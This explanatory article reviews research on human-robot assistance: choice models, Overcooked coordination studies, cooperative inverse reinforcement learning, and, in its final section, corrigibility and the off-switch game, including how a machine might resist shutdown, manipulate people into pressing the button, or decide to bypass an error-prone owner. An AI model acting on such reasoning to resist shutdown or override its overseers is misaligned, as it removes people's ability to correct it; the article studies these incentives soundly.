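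This matters a lot for robots, because a path that runs a millimeter to one side counts as another option. Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction called LESS, which divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \frac{e^{R(\text{path})}}{\text{total similarity to all paths}}$$

The three right-hand routes then share the weight of one, and the chance of going left stays at 50%.

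To see which model fits people better, the researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route on a grid, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%.

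The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). With only 37 people, though, the study can't rule out that the extra routes had a moderate effect. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand routes to the other two. The researchers suspected that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

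A wrong model of choice also distorts what a robot learns. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated path with many close neighbors, because many other paths would have been about as good, and too much from a path with few. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model, the robot inferred preferences best when its model of people matched the one that generated the demonstrations, so LESS helps only if people choose the way it assumes.

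The team then had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. A robot can't compare a demonstration with every possible path, so it uses a random sample of paths. The researchers measured how much the robot's conclusions changed from one sample to another. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. But when the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment cannot show which model was more accurate.

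*LESS is More* won the best technical paper award at the 2020 HRI conference. It provides fairly good evidence that people depart from the Boltzmann model, but mixed evidence that robots should switch to LESS.

### Playing Overcooked with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues asked whether a machine that plays a game extremely well needs a model of people at all. Programs had beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft after practicing largely against copies of themselves. This training works in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes only help. In one example, a program that predicts a score of 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, mistakes hurt both players, and a program that predicts 8 points with a perfect partner may get only 1 if the partner errs.

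The researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup. The researchers designed five kitchens, most of them to make coordination difficult. In one, the cooks carry onions and dishes around a narrow ring and collide if they go in opposite directions.

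The team recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained neural networks to imitate their moves, instead of using the Boltzmann formula. One network served as the training partner for a new agent, and another, trained on different games, stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained only with themselves or with other agents did very well with such partners but much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the human imitator did much better with the simulated person than they did.

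Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human copy scored significantly higher than the one trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a small population of agents (p < 0.01). It beat the best alternative in three kitchens and roughly matched it in the other two.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in the simulations, probably because real people adapt. Agents trained by playing with themselves kept going one way around the ring and colliding with people, but people learned to get out of the way. The simulated humans, which were models copied from human play, did not learn during a game, so the simulations made the inflexible agents look worse than they were with real partners.

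Some people did not cooperate at all and instead watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues dropped 41 games, including these and some in which the person did nothing or the recording stopped early. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over the agent trained with itself fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Some real users also test a machine's limits, so the weaker result may be closer to what would happen outside an experiment.

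Russell listed this study among the center's first attempts at assistance games with actual humans. It is not strictly an assistance game, because the agent knows the scoring rule from the start. It tests whether a machine can predict how people act rather than whether it can find out what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added preferences that the agent has to discover. In its example, a player dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained only to score points ruins the soup by adding onions.

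Carroll and colleagues also considered whether their agent did better only because the human copy exposed it to more varied situations. Later work gives this some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with several agents, including one trained on deliberately different ways of coordinating. That agent beat the average score of 3.25 that people got with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

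The game has outlasted these methods. *BCR-DRL* (2024) describes it as a standardized benchmark and reuses the original models that imitate human players. In *CooT* (2025), volunteers still played it with unfamiliar agents, making onion soup together.

### How far robotics shaped the research

These experiments all involved one person, one machine and a task that took seconds or minutes. If the robotics labs were responsible for this design, it should be more common in the papers they worked on than in others. Russell attached a list of about 180 publications to the 2020 progress report. The list is incomplete (the 2017 experiment with pushes is missing), but it gives a reasonable picture of who worked on what.

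| Investigator | University | Main subjects on the list | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Human-robot interaction, learning rewards | 54 |
| Tom Griffiths | Princeton | Human thinking and decisions | 38 |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Causality, blame, game theory | 27 |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Assistance games, reliability of learned systems | 20 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robot learning, imitation | 13 |
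| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Markets, auctions, security | 11 |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning | 5 |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Structure of networks | 1 |

Papers with several investigators count once for each of them. Of Dragan's 54 papers, 31 appeared at robotics conferences or in robotics journals. Russell co-authored only five of the 54, all about the assistance game or something very close to it: the CIRL paper, a faster way to solve CIRL games, the off-switch game, a study of when robots should obey, and a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant. Without Dragan, Russell also worked on quite different questions, such as how to attack game-playing agents and how people with different beliefs could share control of a machine.

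The list is consistent with robotics having shaped the research, but does not prove that it did. Russell's 2015 grant proposal already described a cooperative game between a human and a machine. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has one demonstrator and one learner, so a theorist extending it would naturally begin with two players. Two players who share a payoff are also much easier to analyze mathematically than a crowd with conflicting aims. Russell also argued that the two players can represent humanity and its machines, each taken as a whole.

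The labs' influence on the experiments and on the model of human choice is much clearer than their influence on the original idea. Without Dragan and Abbeel, Russell would probably still have written down some kind of two-player game, but it is less clear that anyone else at the center would have tested it on a robot arm.

The physical tasks left out much of what had worried Russell. A person standing next to a robot arm can see what it is doing wrong and push it, but users may not be able to correct a machine more capable than they are. The person's preferences also stay the same throughout a 15-second task, whereas the software in Russell's social media example changes what people like. He acknowledged in 2020 that the first version of his model assumes stable preferences, and a machine built on that assumption might change them. The center has since broadened its range somewhat, and now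 lists a senior scientist, Jonathan Stray, who works on recommender systems, and two newer faculty members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who study health and society.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan worked on another gap, conflict between people, in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (2020). Volunteers had to make decisions on behalf of several people who wanted different things. According to CHAI, the aim was to find out what people consider fair, so that researchers could compare the behavior of future AI systems with it.

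Most of Griffiths's other papers were about the human mind. With Falk Lieder, he argued that many apparent errors result from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. For example, people who start from an arbitrary number and adjust it too little may stop because further thought isn't worth the trouble. This offers an explanation for mistakes that the Boltzmann model treats as random noise of a fixed strength. Griffiths also worked with Russell on predicting human decisions by combining psychological theory with machine learning. He and Dragan co-wrote five papers, including the Overcooked study, so the cognitive scientists had a regular connection to the robotics work.

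Professors at the Cornell and Michigan branches account for 44 of the listed publications, none co-authored with Russell, Dragan, Abbeel or Griffiths. Singh's group came closest to the center's main subject, with work on inferring a person's reward function over a series of tasks and on asking which side effects the person would mind. Halpern wrote about what it means for one event to cause another, who deserves blame when several agents act together, and how games change when the players have limited computing power. Wellman studied auctions, computer security and traders who manipulate financial markets. In most of these settings the agents want different things and may deceive one another. An assistance game rules this out because its players share the same payoff.

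## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

One way to build a helpful robot is to have it watch people, infer their reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then act on that function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with this approach. The first is that the robot would adopt the reward function as its own, so a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the person's reward. The second problem is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is only trying to do the task well, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good learner might ask what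 the button with the steam symbol does. To allow for this kind of teaching and learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the interaction as a game that the person and the robot play together.

### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human H and a robot R. The right-hand column applies the definition to the cleaning robot and its owner.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
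|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States of the world, which both players see | Dirty or clean, cups straight or not |
| $A^H$ | The human's actions | Straighten the cups or leave them |
| $A^R$ | The robot's actions | Wait, do the quick job, do the thorough job |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How likely each job is to leave the kitchen clean |
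| $\Theta$ | Possible reward parameters; only the human sees the true one, θ | Prefers speed, prefers tidiness |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward that both players get | The value of each job to this owner |
| $P_0(s, \theta)$ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | 60% speed, 40% tidiness |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | How much less tomorrow counts than today |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from $P_0$, and θ stays the same throughout. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each round, the players look at the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both receive the same reward, but the robot can't use it as evidence, since it would often reveal θ. Each player then sees the other's action, and $T$ produces the state for the next round.

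Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Both policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The human teaches and the robot learns when a better-informed robot will earn more reward for the human, since neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself.

After each round the robot updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

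$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, \theta')}$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the human's policy, the probability of each action for each kind of owner. In the earlier version of the kitchen, straight cups raised the robot's belief in tidiness only from 40% to 67%, and a robot that watched could expect a reward of 7.2. In the game the owner can choose a policy with the robot in mind. If tidy owners always straighten the cups and the others never do, the same update gives

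$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0} = 1$$

The robot then always does the right job, and the expected reward rises to $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$, minus the effort of straightening cups.

### An earlier model of assistance

Much of this had appeared in earlier work. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that shares the user's objective and sees the world and the user's actions, but not the user's goal. The model, called a hidden-goal MDP, is a POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007.

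They also built three working assistants. People tried two of them in simple computer games, and the third offered shortcuts to users looking for a folder on their computer. All three substantially reduced users' effort.

Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment. The user follows a fixed, possibly poor policy that depends on the current state and the goal but not on what the assistant believes, so the user has no reason to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the hidden-goal MDP a special case of their own model and named its treatment of the user as the main difference. Their human is a second player who can choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

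In the older work, Fern and colleagues also proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as solving POMDPs in general and almost certainly too slow for large problems. Their proof used games in which the user acts at random and reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, but they did not expect real users to behave this way. For a more restricted model, in which users are competent and help never hurts, they showed that a short-sighted assistant does worse than an all-knowing one by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of goals.

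### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that a person should sometimes teach a robot. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

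The robot gets no more evidence after the human moves, so its best choice is to act as though θ equals the average value in its belief. For instance, if it knows that θ is below one third, it acts as though θ were one sixth and makes 90 staples, for an expected 75 points, compared with the 50 points it would get from making 50 of each, whatever the value of θ.

Suppose that the human acts as if alone, which the paper calls demonstration by expert. This human makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5, two staples when it is below 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. The robot expects this and copies the choice on a larger scale. If θ = 0.49, the human's two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.

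The same owner could make one of each. This gives up 0.02 points at once, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, so the total is 51. The human should therefore compare three totals:

- two staples, then 90 staples from the robot: $92(1-\theta)$
- one of each, then 50 of each: $51$
- two paperclips, then 90 paperclips: $92\theta$

The middle option is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that knows the human will choose this way still has no reason to change its own behavior, so each policy is a best response to the other. This proves the paper's theorem that in some games the best reply to an IRL robot is not an expert demonstration.

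The theorem says nothing about how much teaching is worth, and in this example it is worth very little on average. The averages over all values of θ are:

| How they play | Average total |
|---|---|
| The robot ignores the human and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| The human makes one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| The human acts as if alone | 69.00 |
| The human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
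| The robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Ordinary IRL already brings almost the whole benefit. Teaching adds only 0.27 points, but that is nearly all that was left to gain. This gain goes entirely to the 11% of owners who are close to indifferent, and it approaches 5 points for an owner just above or below 0.5. Too much teaching does harm, as the second row shows, because an owner with a clear preference gets a mixture.

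### Simulated teachers on a grid

The paper's experiment tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem. The robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. A simulated human steered it for the first half of the game while it learned, and then it restarted from a random square and steered itself. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest around one point on the grid, and θ was the list of weights.

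The robot used a standard IRL method called maximum-entropy IRL. One simulated human was an expert who went for the most reward. The other chose its path τ by a rule meant to approximate the best way to teach such a robot:

$$\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along that path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the sum the robot would expect, on average, from someone with that θ. The teacher gives up some reward to follow a path that is typical of its preferences, and η sets how much. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The teacher instead visits both valuable areas.

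Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random values of θ and tested both humans on each. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The robot had lower regret after lessons from the teacher, and its estimates were also closer to the truth on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). They showed the average regrets in a bar chart without giving the numbers, and the test statistics show that the advantage was consistent but not how large it was.

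Both humans in the experiment were computer programs, and the teacher followed a rule designed for the robot's algorithm. The experiment supports the claim that a person could do better by teaching, but it can't show that people do.

A follow-up experiment varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate competence. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many values of θ that share the same best path.

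### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies requires planning for two players who know different things. This is usually very hard, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen, and general methods take doubly exponential time. The main theorem in the CIRL paper reduces the game to an ordinary POMDP with a single decision maker.

The proof adapts a method from control theory. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In every round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for each θ, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator and the robot both see this action and update their beliefs about θ. Every pair of policies corresponds to some plan for the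 coordinator, so the best plan gives the best pair.

The coordinator's problem is fairly small because θ is the only private information in the game. Its hidden state is one of the $|S| \times |\Theta|$ combinations of a world state and a θ, whereas a general two-player problem would also have to include each player's private history. The theorem also means that the robot needs to keep only the current state and its belief about θ. A reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) found the proof in the supplement either wrong or unclear, but later work has relied on the result.

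The drawback is that $|A^H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ reward parameters give $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules, and the coordinator can combine each one with any of the robot's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to avoid listing all the rules.

POMDP planners usually work backward from the last round. They build up plans for the robot of the form "do this now, then follow one of these later plans depending on what the human does", and record the value of each plan in every state, with θ counted as part of the state. By the time the planner considers an earlier round, it already knows how the robot would respond to every human action and what the response would be worth to each kind of human. It can therefore work out the human's best action for each θ separately. The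 new formula for the value of a plan σ is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where $a^R$ is the robot's action now and $v(a^H)$ is the plan it will follow if the human does $a^H$. This is a version of the Bellman update, the standard step for calculating values backward in time. The "max" replaces the search through rules. With six values of θ and three human actions, the planner makes 18 comparisons for each world state where it would otherwise have to consider 729 rules. It never discards the human's best action, so the final answer is still optimal.

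Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game. The human wants one of several dishes and can't tell the robot which. In each turn both players add one ingredient or nothing, and they score 1 if they finish the right dish. With two ingredients, planning took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
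| 2 | 27 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 |

For three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods, since it gave both players more actions. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

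The same idea speeds up approximate planners, which sample possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted planner scored 0.63 on average after 30,000 samples and the ordinary one 0.43, although the results varied a lot (±0.22 and ±0.18). The researchers also solved a game with about 10 billion states. They still considered themselves far from dealing with the real world, and the modified problem is still a POMDP, with all the difficulty that Fern and colleagues had found.

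### Two players, one code

The coordinator gives both players their instructions before the game begins. Engineers can't program the human as they can the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that instructing the human this way is infeasible in reality. Their best pair of policies shows what a human and a robot could achieve if they had agreed on everything in advance.

Without an agreement, the person and the robot may use different codes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object is the natural code, but pressing it for the red object works equally well if both follow that code.

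The paperclip game also has a reversed code. An owner who values only staples could make two paperclips, and a robot that understood the code would make 90 staples, for a total of 90 points, nearly as good as the 92 from the natural code. But if the owner uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one, the owner makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is 2 points.

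Fisac and colleagues replied that people are good at settling on the obvious option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. This is convincing for colored buttons but less so for the codes that CIRL planners find. In one of the games that Malik and colleagues solved, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich waits for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but the robot interprets it as "not soup". In a similar game from Fisac and colleagues, the dishes are soup and salad, and waiting means soup, because a person who wanted salad would have added spinach. So the meaning of waiting depends on the menu, and a cook would have to work it out again each time.

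Perhaps the players could learn a common code as they go. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note from a workshop, gives conditions under which the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing policy alone. The note describes these conditions as "arguably very strong". Even when they hold, the guarantee is weak, because the reversed paperclip code is also a Nash equilibrium, and so are some much worse arrangements.

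Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, made this problem one of the main points of his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He studied a robot that pulls the levers of several slot machines for a person who is still learning which one pays best. If the person chooses levers purely as signals to the robot, the pair can learn as fast as is theoretically possible, but if the robot decodes the signals wrongly, the results can be arbitrarily bad. He concluded that a robot needs a strategy that still works when people do not behave as planned.

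### People who do not teach

Even with an agreed code, the robot needs to know how reliably people follow it. The 2016 solution assumes that humans are perfectly rational. Fisac and colleagues instead modeled them as Boltzmann-rational.

In this version, the human sees the robot's action before choosing their own. The value of the human's action depends partly on what the robot will believe afterwards, so the human prefers actions that will correct a mistaken belief. The robot, in turn, interprets each human action as one chosen with its beliefs in mind. Because each side's behavior depends on the other's, the planner searches for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues called such a human *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*, a term from the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

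They compared this with ordinary IRL in a cooking game with four recipes. The figures are the share of games in which the pair made the right dish, and a higher β means the human makes fewer errors.

| Modeled human | IRL | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In these simulations the robot always had the right model of the human. Malik and colleagues, whose update also works for Boltzmann-rational humans, tested some wrong models. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the human made random errors. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the human also made random errors. A pilot study found some signs that real people teach a robot, but the researchers called it very preliminary.

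A challenge came from inside the center. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what a robot should assume when it doesn't know whether someone is teaching. A *literal* human acts as if alone, and a literal robot expects that. A teaching human picks actions that inform a literal robot, and a pragmatic robot expects to be taught. Milli and Dragan proved that the four possible pairs rank as follows, from the highest shared payoff to the lowest, though neighbors on the list can tie:

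1. a teaching human with a pragmatic robot
2. a teaching human with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a pragmatic robot

Each step down the list has a one-line proof. The pragmatic robot is the best reply to a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the payoff. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal human, because teaching is meant to improve the result. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that human. The ranking holds in every game with a shared payoff, and it puts the pragmatic robot in both the best pair and the worst, with the literal robot's two pairs in between.

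Milli and Dragan then checked this against data that other researchers had collected from 60 people online. The participants moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and got a bonus based on how the learner then scored.

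As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The theory also predicted that the pragmatic robot would have a clear advantage with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot inferred the reward function at least as well even from them, though its lead was not statistically significant.

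Part of the reason seems to be that people vary. Only 70% of those who were supposed to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

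Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a model of people that predicted the participants' moves much more accurately, but the robot did no better. They proved with a small example that a model can become better at predicting behavior and worse at inferring what caused it. In the example, one model makes nine observations four times as likely as the other does. But when Bayes' rule is used to infer the causes of the observations, the better predictor gives the true causes a joint probability of 0.125, and the other model gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second probability; the corrected value supports its claim.) Predicting moves that everyone makes doesn't help a robot, because those moves don't distinguish one kind of person from another.

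Milli and Dragan suggested making robots that are easier to teach, and thought simpler robots might be easier to teach. Their data came from one kind of puzzle, in which people gave a complete demonstration before the learner acted. The result may not hold in the full game, where a person working alongside a robot can see its mistakes and respond.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defended the pragmatic robot on different grounds. Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, is the Fisac of the 2017 paper. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

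Suppose the robot starts out 20% confident in A, and the person, who does want A, puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that everyone who wants A would do this, as would half of those who want B. Its confidence in A becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had started with the top, the robot would still have finished B. Nothing the person does can produce shape A, and this is true whenever the robot's initial confidence in A is below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, since the person can't correct it in time.

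A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wants B can avoid confusion by starting with the top, without losing any reward. It therefore reads a block at the side as a request for A. This also partly solves the problem of agreeing on a code, because both players can work one out from how a person would build alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning is enough to solve any game in which every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward.

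They argued that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is right. The block game shows how this fits with Milli and Dragan's result. If 20% of people want A, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, so it is right for the 80% of people who want B and wrong for everyone else. With the pragmatic robot, literal humans who want B get the wrong shape half the time, because they start at the side without meaning anything by it. The pragmatic robot is therefore less accurate than the literal robot with people who do not teach, as the ranking implies, but anyone who learns how it interprets the first block can get either shape.

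Which robot is better therefore depends on whether its users can learn its code, and on how much harm it does while they are learning. No people took part in this study. The proof also assumes a nearly perfectly rational human, because the only reason to start B with the top is that the robot might otherwise make a mistake, and that reason weakens as the robot becomes more reliable. For games in which sending a signal carries a penalty or several goals share a signal, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the full solution too slow to compute while a robot is working.

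## The off-switch game, and when the argument for deference fails

If a machine does the wrong thing and nobody can redirect it, the last resort is to turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford asked how to build a machine that has no such reason. They called a machine *corrigible* if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible machine also tends to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the damage, and any new machines it builds are corrigible too.

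### The shutdown problem before CHAI

Soares and colleagues studied a machine with a shutdown button as a small test case. They wanted a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, with five properties:

- The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get people to press it.
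- It builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Researchers still disagree about this list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third requirement, because it may be good for a machine to encourage people to shut it down when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

The simplest approach is to reward normal work when the button is up and reward shutting down when it is pressed. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from normal work. If shutting down is worth only 2, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is worth 50, the machine gains by frightening people into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had developed a method called *utility indifference*, which adjusts the reward for shutting down so that it always equals what the machine would otherwise have expected.

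The version of indifference in the paper fails in two ways. First, a machine writing software for heavy construction equipment won't accept even a tiny delay to make the equipment stop when someone presses the button, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Second, suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10 points, and the adjustment makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm.

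Soares and colleagues also considered making the machine uncertain about its own utility function, and rejected the idea in a few sentences. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction and assume they can stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it still resists when the programmers try to make it stop drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake they want to correct. This objection appeared in January 2015, 22 months before the preprint of the CHAI paper that relied on uncertainty.

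### Why an uncertain robot waits

*The Off-Switch Game* presents a very small assistance game in which the robot makes a single decision. It has one possible action, worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it act or switch the robot off.

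Suppose the cleaning robot is about to throw away a stack of papers on the kitchen table. There is a 70% chance that they are junk, in which case $U = +10$, and a 30% chance that the owner needs them, in which case $U = -10$. Acting at once is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 4$$

If the robot waits, a rational owner allows the action when the papers are junk and stops it when they are not. Waiting is therefore worth

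$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

so the robot gains 3 points by leaving the decision to the owner.

In general, a rational human turns $U$ into the larger of $U$ and 0. A robot that does not wait has to choose between acting and switching itself off on the basis of the average. The value of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

This is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, $\Delta$ is strictly greater than 0, and waiting is the only best choice.

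The proof depends on the human's decision carrying information about $U$. If lightning switched off the robot 30% of the time, whether or not the papers were junk, waiting would be worth only $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$. A robot that believes the human's decision is just as unrelated to $U$ gains nothing by leaving its off switch alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result also requires a machine that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

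### Human mistakes and shrinking uncertainty

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever way the truth lies. The owner allows the action in $1-e$ of the cases where the papers are junk and in $e$ of the cases where they are not, so waiting is worth

$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 + 0.3e \times (-10) = 7 - 10e$$

If the owner is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6. At an error rate of $e = 0.3$, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, and at higher rates the robot does better to bypass the owner. The paper also uses the Boltzmann model, but it divides values by β instead of multiplying them, so a higher β means more errors. With these stakes, a 30% error rate corresponds to a β of about 11.8.

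The robot's uncertainty matters just as much. If it assigns probability $p$ to the papers being junk, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10p - 10e$.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are junk | Acting | Waiting for an owner who never errs | Gain from waiting | Owner's error rate at which deference stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
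| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

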